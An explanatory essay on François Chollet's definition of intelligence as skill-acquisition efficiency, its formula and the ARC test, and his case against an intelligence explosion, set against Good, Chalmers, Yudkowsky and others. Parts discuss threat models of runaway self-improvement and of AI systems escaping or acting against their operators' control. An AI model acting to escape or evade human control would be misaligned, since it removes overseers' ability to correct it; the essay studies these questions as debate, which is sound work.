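# François Chollet's definition of intelligence and his case against AI catastrophe

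## What does Chollet argue, and how do the parts fit together?

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Since 2012 he has also argued that machines will not rapidly improve themselves to a level far beyond human reach. He has publicly dismissed the fear that AI could end humanity, mostly for reasons he gives in his writing on intelligence and self-improvement.

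Chollet became known for Keras, a free software library he released in 2015 that gives programmers a simple way to build neural networks. Manning's *about the authors*, a note from the publisher of his textbook, lists Google, Netflix, CERN and NASA among Keras's users. Chollet spent nearly a decade at Google, according to Maginative's *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*, and while there he created ARC (later ARC-AGI), a test made of puzzles meant to be new to whoever takes it. He and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop ran a $1 million competition around the test, the ARC Prize, which they turned into a nonprofit in January 2025. A week later they announced a company, Ndea, which combines deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind nearly all current AI) with program synthesis, in which software writes programs to solve a given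 problem. Chollet told followers that Ndea had a small but real chance of building AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight" (quoted in The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*).

### The ideas he is arguing about

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict the next fragment of text by training on a huge amount of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and use software tools. Most of the current argument about AI risk concerns these models and any systems developed from them.

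Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for what the large AI companies say they are trying to build. SiliconANGLE (2025), reporting on Ndea, gave the everyday definition of AGI as a system that can perform any task as well as a human can. Chollet uses the term to mean a system that acquires new skills as efficiently as a human does. A system could fit the first definition but not the second, because a developer might in principle prepare it for every task on a long list without giving it much ability to learn a task that isn't on the list.

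The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

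The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into steps that help to locate Chollet's disagreement. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks years would not be an unreasonable reading. He allows for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. He also notes that the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

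Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines design ever faster processors and so do the next round of design in less time. If the two are combined, and each generation takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the calendar time per generation keeps halving, from two years to one to six months. Mathematically, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics rules this out, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

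People who worry about this use two further terms. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. An intelligence explosion could lead to loss of control, which could lead to extinction. But operators could also lose control of a system without an explosion, and an explosion might end well. Much of Chollet's case depends on which of these outcomes he is denying.

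### The texts in order

Chollet first argued against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), a blog essay whose title uses the popular name for a runaway of the kind Good described. He wrote that the idea made no sense to him for reasons "reaching back to the very definition of intelligence", but he set those reasons aside and argued from the history of science. Scientists and computers had multiplied exponentially, he said, while real understanding had grown only linearly, because each discovery in a field leaves harder ones to make. He told readers to treat his mathematical model as something they had read "on a random blog". The essay ends with advice to young researchers, in which Chollet calls intelligence a "meta-skill" that determines one's ability to gain new skills, an early version of his later definition.

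Chollet returned to the postponed objection in an essay of 27 November 2017, which he now lists on his website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of the view Chollet was attacking, answered it within weeks. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the essay's original, stronger title, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The change matters to anyone who wants reassurance from the essay, because an implausible event might still deserve precautions that an impossible one would not.

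Chollet published *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) two years after the two essays, and it addresses a different question. It is a research paper about how to measure progress in AI, and it contains the formal definition of intelligence and the first ARC test. In it, Chollet complains that his field had spent decades rewarding machines for beating people at board games and video games without settling what intelligence was.

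### The argument in eight premises

Chollet has never published a single argument that runs from his definition of intelligence to the safety of AI. The version below assembles one from texts he wrote years apart and for different purposes. Strand A of the argument concerns existing systems, and strand B concerns systems that people may build later.

| | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
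| A1 | Intelligence is not skill. | How does Chollet define and measure intelligence? |
| A2 | Current systems have skill but little intelligence. | Do current systems still lack fluid intelligence? |
| A3 | A system without intelligence cannot cope with the unforeseen. | Would a skilled system with little intelligence be safe? |
| A4 | So it cannot escape human control. | Would a skilled system with little intelligence be safe? |
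| B1 | Intelligence is bound to its environment. | Is intelligence bound to its environment? |
| B2 | Self-improvement meets bottlenecks. | Do bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion? |
| B3 | So there will be no intelligence explosion. | Do bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion? |
| B4 | So there will be no sudden catastrophe. | What does the whole argument support? |

The section "What has Chollet said in public about existential risk?" separately covers Chollet's own statements about extinction, which show how far he himself goes towards A4 and B4.

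### Strand A: the systems of today

A1 comes from the 2019 paper and is easiest to explain with chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and we rightly take their skill as a sign of intelligence. A chess program can make the same moves without that ability. Its programmers may have written the knowledge in, or given it more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet says experimenters can "buy" as much skill as they like this way, and the intelligence on display then belongs to the people who made the program. He concludes that no single task can prove a machine intelligent, unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range.

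A2 applies this to real machines, and Chollet has repeated the claim as AI systems have changed. In July 2017 he described deep-learning models as capable only of "local generalization", meaning that they adapt only to situations very close to past data. In 2019 he called AI systems brittle and data-hungry. He later extended the criticism to large language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived his remark that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into these models. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that in spring 2026 he was still saying that existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) measure knowledge more than reasoning. A2 is the premise most vulnerable to going out of date, since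 a single new model can overturn it, and Chollet has revised his own forecasts over this period.

In a January 2025 remark that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog, Chollet wrote that failing the first ARC-AGI test shows a "near-total inability" to adapt or solve problems in unfamiliar situations. Passing it, he wrote, shows that a system has some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than apply stored knowledge), but gives little indication of how much. So he treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and the "little" in A2 can gradually become less accurate, with no single day on which A2 becomes false.

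That same remark contains most of A3, because it ties a lack of intelligence directly to an inability to handle new situations. Chollet makes a milder claim in the 2019 paper, where he writes that skill at a fixed task is a perfectly good measure when that task is all we want done. It falls short when we need a machine, such as a fully self-driving car or a household robot, to handle situations that its creator "did not plan for".

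The step from A3 to A4 is longer. Getting from "cannot handle the unplanned" to "cannot escape human control" requires assuming that escape would take a good deal of improvisation, because operators would notice and respond, and the machine would face a situation its training had not prepared it for. Chollet's 2019 paper is about whether machines are useful and how to measure them, not control, so A4 is a reconstruction. It is the most natural way to connect what he says about intelligence with what he says about extinction, but it has less direct support in his writing than the three premises before it.

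### Strand B: the systems of the future

Chollet's simplest explanation of B1 comes from a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He says that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, "like the height of a building", which a builder can always increase. Chollet argues that intelligence comes from the interaction between a brain, a body and an environment, so improving the brain alone need not increase intelligence. Einstein, he says, might have stayed a patent clerk had he not met a great problem at the right time. B1 challenges the assumption beneath Chalmers's steps, that each machine has an amount of intelligence which its successor can exceed.

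B2 does not depend on B1. Even if a machine's intelligence could rise on its own, Chollet argues, no system exists in isolation, and speeding up one part of it makes some other part the limit. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says self-improvement is real but typically fails to explode. His example in the 2017 essay is civilisation, which has long used its tools to make better tools. The 2012 essay makes a cruder version of the argument, about an AI that researches AI and rewrites itself with every finding. In his model, important discoveries run out faster than the machine speeds up, and its progress eventually sinks towards zero unless somebody supplies it with exponentially growing computing power. His hope for Ndea, of improvement "with no bottlenecks in sight", fits awkwardly with this argument.

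B3 is a narrower claim than readers often take it to be, because Chollet does not treat human intelligence as a ceiling. In the passages that MIRI reproduces from the 2017 essay, he expects that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single human, but he denies that such a brain could then build its own superior on its own. When he considers whether future AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, he answers, "No, no more than any of us can." He thinks they would contribute to a process that billions of people and machines carry on together at a roughly steady pace.

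B4 turns this claim about pace into a claim about safety. This step again relies on an unstated assumption, that slow change gives people time to notice and correct problems. The word "sudden" also limits the conclusion, so a harm that built up over thirty years would be compatible with everything in strand B.

### How the strands depend on each other

Strand A can hold only while machines lack intelligence in Chollet's sense. He expects this to change, and he co-founded a company, Ndea, to bring the change about. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs Ndea, publishes the firm's description of itself as "entirely focused on developing and operationalizing AGI". Once Ndea or anyone else succeeds, A2 will be false of the new system, and any remaining reassurance must come from strand B. Strand B does not limit what a machine can do without improving itself, so it gives no protection against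 a present-day system that does serious damage with its existing abilities. Anyone who wants to conclude that AI poses no threat to humanity, now or later, therefore needs both strands.

The word "intelligence" may also not mean the same thing in both texts. In the 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Two years later, he offered ARC as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". His view may have been consistent throughout, with "general" meaning unlimited in the first text and broad by human standards in the second. But he did not yet have the 2019 definition when he wrote the essay, and evidence against A1 does not automatically count against B1.

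## How does Chollet define and measure intelligence?

In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need most of the abilities involved in human thought to beat the best chess players. Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, wrote that the game calls for planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People do need these abilities to play chess, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on hand-built chess knowledge and a search through possible moves. Chollet writes in his 2019 paper that researchers learned from the project how to build a chess machine but very little about the mind. He argues that a person can apply general abilities to chess, but nobody can work back from skill at chess to the general abilities.

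Deep Blue's engineers programmed its skill by hand. Developers can also supply skill through data, which Chollet illustrates with a lookup table that stores every situation it has encountered together with the right action. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar old one. The table learns in a limited sense, but how far it can generalize beyond its stored cases depends only on its rule for judging similarity, and adding cases doesn't change that rule. Still, if developers can generate as many cases as they like, as they can for any video game, the table will eventually play the game superbly.

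OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, came close to this in practice. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet concluded that the deep-learning models of 2019 were conceptually similar to the lookup table. He allowed that later methods might generalize better, but said that winning more games would not show that they did.

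### Levels of generalization

Chollet informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A game-playing program may play well in a position it has never seen because its programmer anticipated it. Chollet therefore prefers a strict standard, "developer-aware" generalization, under which a situation counts as new only if neither the system nor its developer has encountered it.

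He then grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game doesn't generalize at all, because it never meets a situation it hasn't already covered. Local generalization, or robustness, means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when a program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it hasn't seen. Broad generalization, or flexibility, means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen, as a robot would if it could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet credited it to humans and possibly some other species, and placed all machine learning since the 1950s at the local level.

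Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization across the tasks of human life, which he says is general only in a limited sense. He uses "universality" to mean competence at any task that could practically be tackled in our universe. He rejects universality as a goal for AI because he thinks that intelligence is always tied to some range of tasks and that even human intelligence is highly specialized.

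### The definition and its set-up

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience, and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it receives any data from it. Experience is the task-relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much of the task's solution cannot be obtained directly from the training situations. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks not known to them in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

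To make his definition exact, Chollet splits what we usually call "an AI" into two parts. The *intelligent system* learns and produces a *skill program*, which does the task. For example, a training algorithm for neural networks would be an intelligent system, and the trained network that plays one game would be a skill program.

Training is a loop. The task presents a situation, the intelligent system writes a skill program, and the program responds. The task then scores the response and returns feedback, which the intelligent system uses to update itself before the next round. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is called a *curriculum*. After training, the last skill program responds to new situations without the intelligent system. Skill is that program's average score over all possible evaluations.

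Chollet attributes skill to a program and intelligence to whatever wrote it. If an engineer writes a chatbot by typing in an answer to each possible question, the chatbot is the skill program and the engineer is the intelligent system. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

### Measuring information by the length of programs

Chollet takes the units for these three quantities from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros contains little information because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Chollet writes H(s) for the length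 of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. The length of t isn't counted, so H(s | t) is small if s is a lightly edited copy of t.

Programs are themselves strings, so the same measure applies to them. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level of skill during evaluation. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations, and IS₀ the intelligent system as it stood before training. Generalization difficulty is then

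$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\ IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

This is the share of the solution that someone would still have to supply after being handed both the starting system and the best training-time program. If the training-time program already works in evaluation, the difficulty is zero. If it gives no help at all, the difficulty is close to 1. (Chollet's wording at this point is the wrong way round: he describes the quantity as the fraction that the training solution *explains*, but his formula and the examples that follow it give the fraction left unexplained.)

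Chollet uses three points on a line to show that the shortest program that fits past data may fail on new cases, so a learner preparing for an uncertain future has to keep information that looked useless in the past. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "positive numbers are true", but this rule fails if the evaluation includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

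Priors measure how much of the solution the system has at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts as a prior. A chess learner that has memorized a cookery encyclopedia has hardly any more priors about chess than one that hasn't.

Experience takes a little more work. At each step of training, Chollet asks how much the new data could reduce the information still missing from the solution, given the state the system is in at that moment:

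$$E_t = H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t,\ data_t)$$

He adds this up over all the steps and divides by H(Sol). Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing. Suppose two learners follow the same curriculum, and the fast one gets all it needs from the first ten steps while the slow one needs a hundred. The fast learner's experience then covers ten steps, and the slow learner's covers all hundred. A slow enough learner can therefore have a total above 1.

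### The formula

The full measure, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left( \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right)$$

The fraction at the core of the formula divides a task's generalization difficulty by all the relevant information the system had, from priors or from experience. The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill, θ, and p_C is the probability of that curriculum. The sum leaves out curricula that end in failure, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score. The term ω is the value that whoever is measuring places on reaching θ. The formula then averages over all the tasks in the scope. Chollet also gives a second version, which replaces the required skill with the highest skill the system can reach.

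In an invented example of how the ratio works, two systems learn the same new card game and end up playing it equally well. For simplicity, each has only one possible curriculum, and all the weights (ω, θ and p) are 1.

| | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.0 |
| System B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ 1.0 = 0.2 |

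A and B would draw in a tournament, but on Chollet's measure A is ten times as intelligent. B's engineers built in half of the relevant information, and its training covered most of what it would later face. Chollet defines a game's difficulty relative to the starting system and its curriculum, so the same game can be almost entirely new to A and mostly familiar to B. Built-in knowledge can therefore lower a system's score both by shrinking the numerator and by enlarging the denominator. If A reached the required skill in only half of its possible training runs, with the same ratio each time, its score would fall from 2.0 to 1.0.

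### Why nobody can calculate the score

Every quantity in the fraction depends on H, and no procedure can compute H for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some will run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell us which of them will eventually stop. Chollet accepts this and says that anyone using the formula as a target for building AI would need a "computable approximation" of it.

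The logician Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function stays within any fixed distance of H, so an approximation with a guaranteed margin of error is also impossible. He adds that H depends on the programming language in which we write the programs. Computer scientists usually ignore this because switching languages changes H by no more than a constant. But Chollet's measure uses ratios, and adding a constant to both parts of a ratio can change it greatly. Suppose the generalization difficulty of some task is 1/100 in one language. In a second language, where every program is a million units longer, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly trivial to nearly as hard as possible.

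Researchers could respond by agreeing on a single language with very little knowledge built into it, and Gurevich grants that this would work in principle. He concludes that the mathematics isn't convincing as mathematics (Chollet proves no theorems with it) but that the approach doesn't really depend on it. That seems right, since Chollet's own advice for practical comparisons doesn't use program lengths. He says it would be impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that both can learn, at a fixed level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level.

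### How it differs from universal intelligence

The main competing formal definition is from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychology and AI and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent acts on an environment, which returns observations and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

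*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, writes out their measure as

$$I_{LH}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same measure of complexity as Chollet's H. The sum covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

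Legg and Hutter place no conditions on how an agent works internally. If two agents earn the same rewards in every environment, they are equally intelligent, even if one learned its behaviour and a programmer wrote the other's. Chollet's ratio is meant to distinguish between them. The two measures differ less than this suggests, because Legg and Hutter rely on a broad range of environments to expose an agent that has only narrow preparation. They also use Kasparov and Deep Blue as an example, remarking that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless without human help. Learning speed also affects their measure indirectly, because an agent that wastes its early turns may lose reward.

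Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet more sharply about simplicity. They justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link Legg and Hutter draw between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet's example of three points on a line gives a reason for doubt, because the simplest rule that fits the past gives the wrong answer there.

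Neither definition yields a number. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the universal measure as "only asymptotically computable" and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* replaces the universal measure's infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. But Chollet warns against fixed, published lists because developers can prepare for them. His definition has the practical advantage of guiding test designers to keep the tasks secret, limit practice, and state what knowledge the test assumes.

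### Is intelligence a capacity or a rate?

Quisani, the former student in Gurevich's dialogue, remarks that he always thought of intelligence as "a capacity, rather than a process". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar idea as a counterexample. It describes a language model that consistently gives correct answers to some class of problems and is then frozen, so that nothing it encounters can change it. The model can no longer learn, but on the paper's definition it is still intelligent within its domain. The paper treats the kind of efficiency Chollet measures as separate from intelligence, so a system can be highly intelligent and a poor learner, or the reverse.

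Chollet can easily answer part of this by saying that the ability to learn efficiently is itself a capacity, just as a car's top speed is a property of the car even when it is parked. He would call the frozen model a skill program and say that it has a great deal of skill. The two sides then agree on all the facts about the model and disagree only about which of them to call "intelligence". Chollet claims that his definition is useful for guiding research, not that it is the one true definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which defines intelligence by computational capacity, answers the charge of redefinition more boldly, arguing that the charge assumes there is a "real" intelligence that the definition fails to capture.

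Calling learning efficiency "intelligence" can still confuse people, because they keep falling back on the word's everyday meaning. Chen (2026) argues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that, since many studies find that children learn better than adults, this definition implies that human intelligence declines with age, which is not how people use the word. Chollet could reply that a fair comparison needs the same task, the same final skill and an allowance for what each learner brings. But that may make adults look even less intelligent, since the relevant knowledge they have gathered over a lifetime would count against them as priors. It is probably better to concede that his use of the word differs from the everyday one here.

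Two more of Chen's objections are easier to answer. He argues that the definition would rank AI systems far above people because they can take in hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. But Chollet's ratio counts information, not hours, so a system that needs hundreds of thousands of examples where a person needs three scores poorly. Chen also asks who is more intelligent if one student learns quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly and overtakes later. The formula can rank the two students once someone sets a skill threshold, but the ranking may change with the threshold, and Chollet admits that choosing it is subjective.

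### Is the human-centred scope arbitrary?

Chollet wants AI researchers to measure intelligence over tasks that matter to humans, using human performance as the standard. Chen finds this "somewhat anthropocentric". A programmer's blog post, *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, makes the same criticism of ARC, whose puzzles use two-dimensional grids. The post argues that grids suit human eyes and that a plain list would be a more natural object for reasoning in general.

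Chollet defends measuring intelligence over a human range of tasks by analogy with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so we can speak of general fitness. Yet the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus, and a scale that averaged over every environment in the universe would put all of us near zero. He thinks that any measure of intelligence must likewise choose a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one we currently know how to assess. The scope is arbitrary in the sense that he chose it, but he is open about this and admits that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

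One can accept Chollet's definition without accepting his choice of a human-centred scope. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts the definition, summarizing it as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed, and presents the result as non-anthropocentric. (The summary leaves out generalization difficulty, the numerator in Chollet's formula.) But changing the scope can change which systems rank as more intelligent. A machine that learns human tasks slowly might learn other kinds of tasks very fast, and a human-centred test would miss this. Chollet acknowledges the problem, remarking that we would not even perceive a system as intelligent if its scope had no overlap with our own.

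### Does the measure come down to one kind of puzzle?

Since nobody can calculate the formula, researchers use ARC in its place. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares five families of AGI definitions by how well each could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. Chollet's family gets the top mark for testability, breadth and the clarity of its standard of comparison, and the middle mark for its treatment of autonomy and its stability over time. But Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle might measure aptitude at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately diverse and easy for people, so a machine that fails them has a real gap. Aguilera Briones calls that answer reasonable but doesn't treat it as decisive.

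The objection does not affect the formula, which averages over a whole scope of tasks. It is still serious, because the high mark for testability applies to ARC rather than to the formula. Anyone who reports that a machine has "little intelligence" in Chollet's sense is in practice reporting its results on a set of puzzles, and has to assume that those puzzles represent the scope.

In 2019, Chollet wrote that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and that his larger claims for the test were "highly speculative". He compared them with Newell's hopes for chess. He also suggested testing the theory by checking whether the puzzles people find hard have high generalization difficulty, once someone has a usable way to approximate it. A lack of correlation would count against the formula.

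Such a check would also help answer Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist whom Gurevich asked about the definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He doubts any model can match a word as broad as "intelligence", and thinks whoever proposes one should say which important phenomenon it captures.

### What the definition gives premise A1

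Premise A1, that intelligence is not skill, requires only the possibility that two systems perform equally well but differ in how they came to do so, not the full formula. The example of Systems A and B shows that this possibility is coherent. A critic may prefer another name for what Chollet measures, but the two systems would still differ.

So far, the premise has no bearing on danger. B plays the card game exactly as well as A, and its low score doesn't make it less capable at the tasks its developers prepared it for. Chollet mentions risk once, when listing other kinds of efficiency that a definition might include, but he means the risk a learner runs while gathering experience, as when an animal explores unfamiliar ground.

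## Is intelligence bound to its environment?

Chollet's 2019 formula scores a learner over a chosen range of tasks. In a November 2017 essay, he had already tied intelligence to particular tasks and surroundings, and he drew a much larger conclusion from that link. He argued that believers in an intelligence explosion imagine an isolated brain, which he called a "brain in jar". A blog post, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his summary of the alternative: intelligence is "situational", our environment currently limits us more than our brains do, and most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization.

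In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky rejects the "brain in jar" as a description of his side, saying he knows of no major technical writer on the subject who thinks a mind can solve problems independently of its surroundings. But he thinks some minds work well in a very wide range of surroundings. People can function on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, because the past is as good a guide to the future there as on Earth. Both men accept that intelligence depends on an environment, but they disagree about how much a better brain could achieve in the one we already have.

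### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet based his claim that general intelligence doesn't exist on the no-free-lunch theorem, a result from the mathematics of optimization. Under this theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence has meaning only relative to a specific problem. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialized in being an octopus, and ours in "the problem of being human".

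Three coin tosses illustrate the theorem. Suppose all eight possible sequences of heads and tails are equally likely. If the first two tosses come up heads, only HHH and HHT remain, and they have the same probability, so whichever way we guess the third toss, we will be right half the time. The same is true of longer sequences. Even after a thousand heads in a row, another head is as likely as a tail, so nobody in such a world can learn anything from experience.

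Yudkowsky contrasts this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the early history of probability theory. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that, before the first toss, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any tosses this gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. To get the 5/6, we average the coin's possible chances of heads, θ, and weight each by θ⁴, the probability that such a coin would land heads four times running:

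$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^5\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^4\, d\theta} = \frac{1/6}{1/5} = \frac{5}{6}$$

The rule can learn because it treats some sequences as more likely than others. With three tosses, its starting assumption gives HHH and TTT a probability of 1/4 each and the six mixed sequences 1/12 each. After two heads, HHH is therefore three times as likely as HHT. The theorem still holds, since the rule's gains on the regular sequences exactly offset its losses on the others. But the rule does well in any world where coins have stable biases. If the coin is fair, the rule's estimate soon settles near one half, so it loses little.

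Yudkowsky then arranges four learners from narrow to general.

| Learner | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance | Nothing. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. |
| Laplace's rule | Any fixed bias. It roughly matches the first rule on that rule's own coin after a couple of hundred tosses. |
| A human being | Also patterns in time, such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads for every toss. |
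| Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could run | Any sequence that a program much shorter than the data can generate. |

Each learner copes with more of the environments common in the real world than the one above it does. None of them is general in the theorem's sense, because none does better than chance when all sequences are equally likely. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't matter, because in our world some sequences are more likely than others.

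Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the theorem trivial because it amounts to the claim that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems. He said that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, one participant partly defended Chollet, arguing that if "general" means able to solve every possible problem, random search is the only general intelligence. That is a fair point about the word, but people have a large advantage over octopuses in this universe, even though both would be equally helpless in a random one. A machine could have a similar advantage over people.

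By 2019, Chollet had conceded most of this. He noted in his paper that "every possible problem" in the theorem means a uniform spread of problems, and that the problems of our universe are not spread that way. He now took a different lesson from the theorem, that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. He wrote that the assumptions humans are born with give us our ability to generalize rather than limit it.

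Chollet kept the claim that human minds are specialized and gave better evidence for it. People are bad at planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers, and navigating in four dimensions. When people are shown a few points on a map and asked for the shortest route through all of them, they quickly find one that is close to the best. When asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. These examples show that human intelligence fits a particular niche. They also show how much room there is to exceed human abilities, since even a cheap calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers.

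### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet's second argument is a thought experiment. He imagines putting a newly created human brain into the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asks whether it would learn to use eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days. He thought the brain has "hardcoded conceptions" of a body with grabbing hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head, and that it needs these to take control of a body at all. In a passage quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2018), he added that the linguist Noam Chomsky had argued convincingly that even our ability to develop language is innate. Chollet concluded that a mind can become more intelligent only if its senses, body and environment develop with it. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

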